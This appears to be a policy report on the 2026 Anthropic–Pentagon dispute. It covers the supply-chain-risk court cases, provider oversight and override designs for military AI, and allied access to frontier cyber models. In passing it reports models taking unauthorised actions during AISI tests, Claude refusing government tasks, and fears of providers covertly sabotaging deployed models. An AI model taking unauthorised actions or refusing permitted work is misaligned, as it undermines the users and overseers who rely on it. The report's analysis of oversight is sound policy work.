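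Katsas and a second judge also suggested that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify DoD's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Their court ruled against Anthropic in September under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

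Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in military operations. He later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, the company's leaders had told him DoD would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies asking for such a role and says it offered contract language that ruled out an operational veto. Even on Michael's account, the contract would have required the call, but Claude would have kept working if nobody had made it. A commander following the contract might still have lost valuable time, so DoD had good reason to object to the procedure even if Claude had no backdoor.

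### Seeing how a model is used and being able to stop it

The access that would let a provider check how its model is used can also give it power over the system. Anthropic has almost no such access, so it can't interfere with an operation, but it also can't tell whether DoD is respecting its two restrictions. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has a better chance of noticing a breach because it runs software between the user and the model. The same software could slow down, block or change a military task, by mistake or on purpose.

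DoD's choices in February 2026 are hard to explain as fear that a company would control its model after deployment. On February 27, DoD moved to exclude a company that could not access its deployed model. The same day, it signed a contract with OpenAI, which says it has full discretion over the safeguards running with its models. DoD may have accepted this because it trusted OpenAI more, because the contract's unpublished terms limit what OpenAI can do, or because OpenAI had agreed to let DoD use its models for "all lawful purposes".

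OpenAI's discretion became harder to reconcile with government policy in June, when President Trump issued NSPM-11, which prohibits unapproved changes to military systems. A new classifier that blocks more prompts could count as a material change. OpenAI has less discretion than the company suggests if DoD must approve the classifier first, but the arrangement may conflict with NSPM-11 if DoD approval isn't required.

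A provider might be able to see how the military uses its model but not be able to stop that use, or the other way round.

| | Provider's safeguards cannot block a request | Provider's safeguards can block a request |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider cannot see how the model is used** | Claude Gov | A fixed filter that the provider supplies and DoD installs |
| **Provider can see how the model is used** | Cleared provider staff read the logs, and only DoD can block | OpenAI's deployment, if its classifiers can block |

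A fixed filter is well suited to blocking uses that are nearly always wrong and easy to recognise, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. DoD could test the filter before installing it, and the provider would never need to see a prompt. A fixed filter is poorly suited to preventing mass surveillance, because a single search can look innocent and the breach appears only in the pattern of many searches.

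Letting cleared staff read the logs would work better for surveillance, but more people would learn about secret operations, and DoD would face questions it may not welcome. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation, DoD treated the question as a sign of hostility. The provider would also need a way to act on what its staff found, such as a cleared lawyer or executive who could raise a suspected breach with DoD.

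For urgent work, the two sides could combine blocking with an emergency override. The classifier would stop a suspicious request, a commander could release it immediately by giving a reason, and cleared staff from DoD and the provider would review the decision within a few days. The military would never have to call a company during an operation, and the provider would have evidence if officers routinely used the override to get around the contract. Whoever uses the override must not be able to edit the override log, and DoD would have to agree to the review before the first emergency.

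## Handling a breakdown between a provider and the military

An agency that can't agree on terms with a supplier can normally buy from someone else. In its dispute with Anthropic, DoD threatened harsher measures, either banning the company as a security risk or forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions. DoD chose the ban and designated Anthropic a security risk under two statutes. In August 2026 a court struck down one designation, and a month later another court upheld the other.

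### From talks to an ultimatum

DoD first asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these private talks consistently respectful. The public argument was sharper. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and he returned to the subject in a newspaper interview in February. News stories quoted Hegseth as saying that DoD would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

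On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept DoD's term. He warned that if the company refused, DoD would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with DoD, DoD's partners or any other agency. He said DoD might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. DoD would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without its two restrictions.

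The court later cited the second threat as evidence that DoD did not fear sabotage. DoD could reply that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, which is a common reason for wanting to replace one. That reply makes sense if the worry is that Claude will refuse a task, but not if the worry is that Anthropic will secretly sabotage its model, because forcing a hostile company to keep supplying software would increase the danger.

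The act also might not have given DoD what it wanted. The government has long used it to put defence orders ahead of others for goods that a company already makes. Here DoD would have had to rewrite a supplier's terms of use, and perhaps order the supplier to retrain a model that still refused some work. DoD never tried this, so no court had to decide whether the act allows it.

Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He accepted that DoD makes military decisions but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it requested.

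### The orders of February 27 and the week that followed

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as DoD would get six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing DoD to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

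Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving DoD for up to six months, but the same order forbade military contractors to deal with Anthropic. The two parts were hard to carry out together because Claude reached DoD through contractors such as Palantir and AWS.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, an AI service for federal agencies, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders. The agency that oversees housing finance, which has no obvious role in national security, also stopped using Claude.

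DoD assembled its legal case after the announcement. Michael's four-page memo is dated March 2, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received two letters that day designating it a supply chain risk, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the determination behind the designation it challenged in Washington until March 19.

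DoD's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The California court dates this order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6.

### What the two statutes require

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left DoD's networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can also use it.

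| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, extract data from or otherwise manipulate covered information technology |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
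| Notice | Explanation to congressional committees, including the less intrusive measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay for an urgent national security interest |
| Other steps | Consultation with procurement officials; DoD's rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | The finding must specify which kinds of procurement action it covers |
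| What the agency can do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Court | A federal district court heard Anthropic's challenge | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days of notice |

Much of the later disagreement came from the difference in wording in the first row. "Adversary" suggests a hostile party, and DoD's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". "Any person" could include an American company with no hostile intent.

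Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts and filed both cases on March 9. The California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, while the Washington case concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

### The California judgment

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. Her ruling still allowed DoD to replace Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims.

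Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael's memo cited its increasingly hostile manner in the press as a reason the risk had grown. DoD argued that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years, and that the government acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin replied that the restrictions had been in place for two years without DoD recording any supply chain concern. DoD had also argued that Anthropic could tamper with its model whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk.

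*Due process.* Anthropic had no chance to contest the allegations before the penalties took effect. Lin thought an earlier exchange would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected DoD's mistaken belief that the company had access to deployed models. She found no urgent threat that justified skipping this step.

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, so openly insisting on a contract term did not make Anthropic a potential saboteur. DoD had also broken its own procedure. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of them, and he left the required explanation out of his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. DoD said a reorganisation had given Michael's office this responsibility for AI.

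Choosing Michael to make the assessment was a serious fault, even if a reorganisation allowed it. He was leading the negotiations with Anthropic and had failed to get his terms when he judged whether the company was a threat. An assessment by an office outside the negotiations would have been more credible and might have caught the error about Anthropic's access.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also ruled for several agencies that had taken no part or had taken only interim steps.

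In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty DoD faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting DoD in the Washington case. Fifteen supported Anthropic, including one from former military service secretaries and another from OpenAI and Google employees in their personal capacity.

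### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how DoD obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges already traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal. From then until August, one designation was on hold and the other remained in force.

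On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Rao. They found "ample support" for DoD's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the 2018 act. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The argument over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left DoD unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

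The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. In its view, DoD excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that DoD had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to respond. Anthropic received DoD's decision on reconsideration by June 4, about three months after the designation. Such a review can correct a mistake, but customers may leave before it ends.

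Judge Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government reported that she had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic needed notice first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
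| Was there a supply chain risk? | No, the statute covers covert subversion | Yes, DoD had ample support for finding one |
| Result | DoD lost under section 3252 | DoD's exclusion stands under section 4713 |

The courts disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Anthropic's refusal is a sufficient reason for DoD to stop buying Claude. It is much harder to see how the refusal could justify banning Claude at the housing finance agency or stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for civilian work. The breadth of those measures fits Lin's finding that they were punitive, but the D.C. Circuit did not have to rule on those measures.

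The majority treated past refusals and the argument over the operation as evidence that Claude might fail DoD, but Lin noted that the CDC refusals involved the commercial model and that Amodei had not objected to the operation. A military customer can reasonably worry about a model that declines work, but these incidents are weak evidence that Claude Gov would refuse in combat.

The majority's reasoning could apply to many providers besides Anthropic. Almost every provider, including OpenAI, trains its models to refuse some requests. If such restrictions can support a finding of risk, DoD could make a similar case against most of its AI suppliers. DoD would still have to show that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but that requirement protects suppliers only if courts check that DoD really considered such measures.

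On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The words "any person" favour DoD, but the examples that follow, sabotage and malicious functions, suggest something more sinister than a published restriction.

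The court had not decided on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, so no settlement had ended it by then. As long as both rulings stand, DoD can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't enforce the wider boycott.

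### Replacing Claude and wanting Mythos

The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed around September 1. Around September 10, Michael said 90 percent of classified work had been moved. DoD had therefore slightly overrun its own schedule, despite strong political reasons to finish. It expected to finish by October, but it is unclear whether it did.

The percentage also doesn't measure how well the replacements work. Organisations changing software often move the easy tasks first, so the last tenth may include the tasks where Claude was hardest to replace. DoD would need to compare results on the same tasks before and after the change to know how it affected performance, and it has published no such comparison.

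DoD now regards its earlier dependence on Claude as a mistake, judging by Michael's remarks in May about relying on one partner. That criticism applies more to DoD's planning than to Anthropic, because DoD decided how many models to bring onto its classified networks and how quickly.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's newer models during the dispute. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing senior officials from several agencies. Ten days later, Amodei and White House officials discussed how they might work together. According to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA and NASA were starting to deploy Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. The NSA is part of DoD, which had ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems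 a month earlier.

These contacts continued after the 18-day export restriction in June, and in July officials planned to use Mythos in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Lin thought such cooperation was inconsistent with really believing that Anthropic might poison its software. The cooperation is easier to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's narrower concern about reliability. If Mythos refuses to search a program for flaws, staff can use another tool, and they can check any flaws Mythos reports, but a commander in the middle of an operation may not be able to switch tools or check the output.

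### What ordinary procurement offers

DoD had several ways to stop using Claude without calling Anthropic a security risk. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the department chose a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

| Measure | What it does | Use in a dispute over terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or not renewing the contract | Stops the agency's purchases, usually with payment for work already done | Well suited, because neither side has to prove misconduct |
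| Telling a prime contractor to change models | Replaces the model inside a platform such as Maven | Well suited if the platform can run other models |
| Suspension or debarment | Excludes a company from federal contracts | Poorly suited, because it is mainly for misconduct or serious failures |
| Supply chain designation | Excludes a supplier and its products from the systems covered | Suited to sabotage; disputed for open restrictions |
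| Defense Production Act | Compels a company to supply the government | Untested for removing a model's usage limits |

DoD told the California court that its ordinary powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The difficulty is real, because DoD may have no contract with the company whose model it wants to remove. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo, and that procurement rules already restrict many subcontracts with debarred companies. DoD also had a simpler solution when it knew which model was on which platform. It could tell Palantir which models it would accept and pay for the change.

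Anthropic had offered to help with a handover and could not switch off a model it had already delivered, so a planned exit was still possible after the talks failed.

A better contract would set the terms for ending the agreement before any dispute begins. It could allow either side to leave with six months' notice, during which the agency could keep running the last approved version under the existing usage limits. The provider could then withdraw without interrupting an operation, and the agency would not need to threaten the provider to keep the service running. The parties should also decide who pays for the provider's help and what happens to logs and documents stored with the host.

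A second supplier makes the notice period more useful. Suppose an agency uses one model for 30 tasks, and each of its two technical teams needs two weeks to move a task to another model and test it. Moving everything takes 30 weeks, a month longer than the notice period. If the agency already runs its ten most important tasks on a second model from time to time, it can switch those on the first day and move the other 20 in 20 weeks.

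This protection costs money, because the agency has to authorise two models and test every new version of both. It also fails if both models depend on the same cloud host or integrator. An agency that buys a second licence but never tests the model on its own tasks has done little more than begin preparing a backup.

Having several suppliers would also have reduced the need for a ban. Hegseth told Amodei in February that DoD had many other vendors to choose from. If those vendors' models had already been running on classified networks, Anthropic's refusal would have been an ordinary commercial loss for both sides.

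### Effects on other companies

The clearest effects were on Anthropic's partners and customers. The California court found it undisputed that defence contractors were reviewing their use of Claude before the March injunction and that many were seeking to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts.

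The total cost is less certain. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The injunction stopped most of the measures before anyone could test that forecast. The government argued that the company's growth in the spring showed it had suffered little, but Lin largely discounted this because the growth came after she had intervened.

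Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts, had partnerships frozen and received no clear guidance on products made with Claude's help. TechNet (2026) and three other associations also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. These groups represent companies that want fewer restrictions on suppliers, so their account is not neutral. But the confusion is easy to believe, because a contractor reading Hegseth's post could not tell whether it had to stop using Claude to write software for a civilian customer.

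The September ruling renewed the worry. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. Anthropic warns in its petition for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

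There is less evidence that the dispute changed what other AI developers agreed to. Eight companies accepted DoD's standard in May, but some had already dropped their own limits or shown little interest in having any. OpenAI even obtained its added limit on domestic surveillance three days after Hegseth's post.

The effect on public debate may be larger. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage experts from discussing how people might misuse the technology. A provider that watched the dispute could reasonably decide to keep asking DoD for limits but stop arguing for them in public.

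## Working with more than one government

A provider that sells to several governments has to satisfy each one's testers, secrecy laws and rules on use. Each customer also wants to be sure that nobody else can change or withdraw the model it uses. The provider can't fully promise this, because its home government can overrule it. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and in September it asked developers not to give new models to British testers.

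Suppose an American company supplies the same model to the American, British and French defence ministries. British testers find a jailbreak and classify the details. The company can fix the next version for everyone, but it may not be able to tell the other two ministries what is wrong with the copies they are still running. The French then ask for fewer refusals in intelligence work. If the company changes the model for everyone, the other two ministries have to test a change they did not want. If it trains a separate French version, it must maintain two models, and test results for one apply only partly to the other.

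### Britain's voluntary agreements

AISI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. Its *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes an agreement Microsoft signed in May 2026, which covers ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research into how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced an agreement with CAISI at the same time. A company that deals with AISI and CAISI may be able to prepare one set of models and documents for both.

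The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to, has also signed broader memoranda with three developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) continues the company's research with AISI on capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) says that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, and lists defence and security among the areas where the two sides might work together.

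The December agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), goes furthest on access. In this 36-month memorandum, Google DeepMind offers AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum does not define the phrase, so the company could fulfil the offer by giving AISI a finished model shortly before release or, much more usefully, an early version without safeguards.

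None of the three memoranda is legally binding, so AISI has no legal remedy under them if a company withholds a model. In practice, companies have given AISI more access than the memoranda require.

DSIT wants these companies' products in public services, but it also runs AISI, the institute that looks for faults in their models. The Google DeepMind memorandum mentions a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and states that taking part gives the company no advantage in later procurement. The procurement provision protects competitors, but it does little to protect AISI from pressure to play down a bad result.

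The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes new benchmarks, studies of wider trends, and awkward findings, such as the unauthorised actions that models took during its own tests in July 2026. But the three memoranda do not require it to publish the results for any particular model. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have found nothing, agreed to keep the result private, or never tested the model.

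Some of the AI Security Institute's work with companies is joint research rather than independent testing. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and joint publications, starting with studies of how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy.

### The Ministry of Defence's own rules

The British Ministry of Defence has its own rules for AI, so a good result from AISI does not mean a model is approved for the armed forces. The ministry's 2022 policy allows AI in weapons but calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in those that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a directive published in November 2024, sets out how the ministry's own teams should manage the ethical and safety risks of the AI they develop or buy.

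These rules apply mainly to the ministry's staff, so a supplier needs to know which of them its contract also applies to the supplier. The wording on weapons is about as flexible as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive. The British limit is also the ministry's own policy, which it can change without asking any provider. A company that wants a lasting limit would still have to negotiate it into the contract.

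### France and Mistral

France's armed forces ministry has chosen a domestic provider, Mistral AI. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first protocol with the company in March 2025. The ministry said the aim was to secure leadership and technological sovereignty for French defence.

Army Recognition reports that the ministry then gave notice of a three-year framework agreement on December 16, 2025 and announced it publicly on January 8, 2026, with AMIAD in charge. According to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026), the agreement gives the forces general-purpose models, AI assistants and tools for processing documents. Several public bodies can also use it, including the atomic energy commission (CEA) and the aerospace research centre ONERA. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* explains that a framework agreement lets the ministry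 add and adapt tools over time. The announcement alone therefore does not show how many are in use.

The stated purposes are data analysis, staff work and faster operational decisions. The last could cover anything from planning fuel deliveries to ranking targets. French policy rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it would probably allow an officer to quickly approve a machine's list of targets.

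Mistral (2026) describes further research with AMIAD on robotics and embedded systems, which are computers built into equipment. The research could lead to the edge deployment that OpenAI rules out for DoD, although researching a topic is far from running a model on a weapon.

### What local hosting changes

Mistral says its technology will run entirely on France's own systems and not on foreign or commercial clouds. France has also built a classified supercomputer near Paris. In its October 2024 announcement of the supercomputer, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces said the machine would have no internet connection and that only French citizens with secret clearances would maintain it. A model on such a machine could not send its logs to the developer, and the developer could not change the model remotely.

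That gives the ministry a lot of control over the version it holds. It can decide who uses the model, keep every prompt to itself and refuse an update. But hosting the model doesn't make the ministry its owner, so the licence determines whether France could keep using Mistral's models after the three years, or retrain them without the company.

DoD already has much of this control over Claude Gov. France benefits from choosing Mistral because the company answers to the French government, so an order from Washington to an American developer would not stop Mistral from delivering its next version. If Britain hosted an American model on its own servers, it could probably keep running its copy, but the United States could still block the next version. France would remain exposed in other ways, for example if it could not import enough advanced chips.

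On June 19, 2026, a week after the American export control letter to Anthropic, France declared defence AI an essential security interest. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) cites the rapidly changing battlefield and the need to be ready for a major conflict by 2030. The phrase "essential security interest" resembles the wording of an EU treaty exception for defence trade, so the declaration may make it easier to favour French suppliers.

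Depending on a domestic company also carries risks. If Mistral fell far behind its competitors or refused an important use, the ministry would be in much the same position as DoD when it relied on Claude. France also remains open to American AI. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a report that French organisations were among those joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Using a French model for military work and an American one for cyber defence seems sensible, provided France can manage without the American one at short notice.

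### Allies and the strongest cyber models

Allies' access to Mythos changed several times in 2026. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). In early June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access once they met the company's security requirements. Anthropic had worked with the US government for several weeks before the announcement.

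Ten days later, the export control letter cut off every foreign user. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. On its face, the ban also applied to those British testers.

Lifting the controls did not restore everyone's access. Fortune reported that Fable returned worldwide after what Commerce Secretary Lutnick described as work to ensure its "alignment" with American interests. But Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A foreign hospital or power company in Glasswing could have met all of Anthropic's requirements and still lost access to the model.

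In September, allies had access to different versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that the European Commission had confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that Anthropic withheld the newer Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the UK testing body, around the same time. It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

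The explanation came two weeks later. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI worked on Fable before its June launch, so the official's claim is hard to believe if the policy was to keep models from AISI until after release. The claim is more plausible if the policy was only that American testers should go first.

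The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Sharing them could be dangerous because Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test, and a copy of the model or its findings could leak. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

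But allied governments run much of the same software, so they stay exposed while the United States repairs its own systems. Leaving AISI out also means one fewer experienced team looking for faults while there is still time to fix them. The United States could protect itself with fewer drawbacks by giving both countries' testers the model at the same time and delaying only the wider release.

By October 11 the White House had reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models. The *Telegraph* reported the change first, followed by a Reuters story that The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it. AISI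 has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

Other allies may find it harder to recover access this way. Britain has a testing institute that companies find useful and a long history of sharing intelligence with Washington. The two governments had also agreed to develop tests together, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. That relationship did not prevent the September request, so a smaller ally should not assume its own access is secure.

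Allies also can't base plans on the American framework for testing models, because the White House has not published it. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a "trusted partner" with early access. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Washington may have briefed some allies privately, but a company negotiating with a foreign ministry can't cite a public rule on when that ministry would get a new model.

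Contracts could reduce the damage from another sudden change. A foreign customer's contract could require the provider to report, as soon as the law allows, any order from another government that affects its service. A customer that had already tested a second supplier would then have time to switch, although the warning would not give it access to the next American model.

### Chinese rules

China's civilian AI rules are a poor guide to the terms on which its armed forces use commercial models. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. An army running a model for its own staff seems to be exempt. The 2021 Data Security Law leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

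China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is more relevant to a developer's ability to refuse, because it requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company would therefore have a weaker legal basis than Anthropic for insisting on a ban on surveillance. However, the law does not mention AI models, and it is not evidence of what the military asks companies to do.

Foreign providers have little control over how the Chinese military uses their models once the weights are public. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, for military purposes. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the company had no technical way to prevent it.

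### Four governments compared

| | Who tests | Are results public? | Who hosts | Public limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI and the NSA before release; agencies on their own tasks | Few details about American models | Cloud companies and contractors, in authorised environments | Lawful use, plus the extra limits in OpenAI's published terms |
| United Kingdom | AISI before release; the Ministry of Defence for its own systems | Some, without any duty in the memoranda to publish | The memoranda do not settle this | Human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets |
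| France | AMIAD leads the programme; its role in testing is unclear | None known | The French state | National policy against fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| China | Unclear | None known for military use | Unclear | Civilian rules appear to exempt internal military use |

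## Checking whether practice matches what was agreed

The text of a contract doesn't show whether the two sides are keeping to it. In the United States, the public evidence about practice is mainly usage figures from DoD, press reports, the companies' accounts of their own failures, and questions from Congress. Hardly any of it comes from people whose job was to check compliance with an agreement.

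### A method for checking a promise

An inspector, a legislator or a provider can use the same four steps:

1. State the expectation so that it could turn out to be false. "Responsible use" is too vague to fail, but "an officer looks at the image before approving a target" can fail.
2. Name the evidence that would show whether people meet it.
3. Ask who can see that evidence, and whether any of them are independent of the people under review.
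4. Record what is missing.

Missing evidence does not prove a breach, so the entry should be "not shown", followed by the document or figure that would show whether there was one. The table shows the steps applied to DoD's classified deployments.

| Expectation | Evidence that would show it is met | Who can see the evidence | What the public record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security of the system:* the model can reach only the systems on its approved list | A current ATO, and the results of attempts to break in and to break out | The host, DoD's assessors, an inspector general | Which of the eight companies' products have an ATO at IL6 or IL7 |
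| *Knowledge of capabilities:* the version in use stays below an agreed error rate on the agency's own tasks | Test results for that version, and a list of errors found since | DoD's testers; the provider only through feedback | Pass marks and error rates |
| *Permitted uses:* nobody uses the model to track Americans deliberately | Logs read by someone outside the unit, and legal advice on doubtful searches | DoD, an inspector general, and perhaps OpenAI's cleared staff | Whether anyone reads the logs, or the hidden risk scores in Claude Gov |
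| *Continuing role:* the provider changes nothing without DoD's approval | A list of changes matched to approvals, and access records for the provider's engineers | The host, DoD and the provider | The "System Oversight" terms in OpenAI's contract |

Permitted uses are the hardest to check because the evidence is in long logs full of sensitive text. GenAI.mil, DoD's unclassified platform, had processed more than 57 million prompts by May 2026, according to CDO Magazine (2026). If an inspector read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and found no breach, the inspector could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 broke the rules. That would still allow up to 57,000 breaches. It would be better to concentrate on searches that name Americans, use purchased data or have high risk scores. The inspector should also read whole sessions, not just single searches.

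### GenAI.mil and its 1.3 million users

DoD's main public evidence of success is the number of people who have used GenAI.mil. DoD announced 1.3 million users on May 1. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Michael put the figure at 1.5 million in June, up from 80,000 in December. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million by the start of September, out of a workforce of about 3 million.

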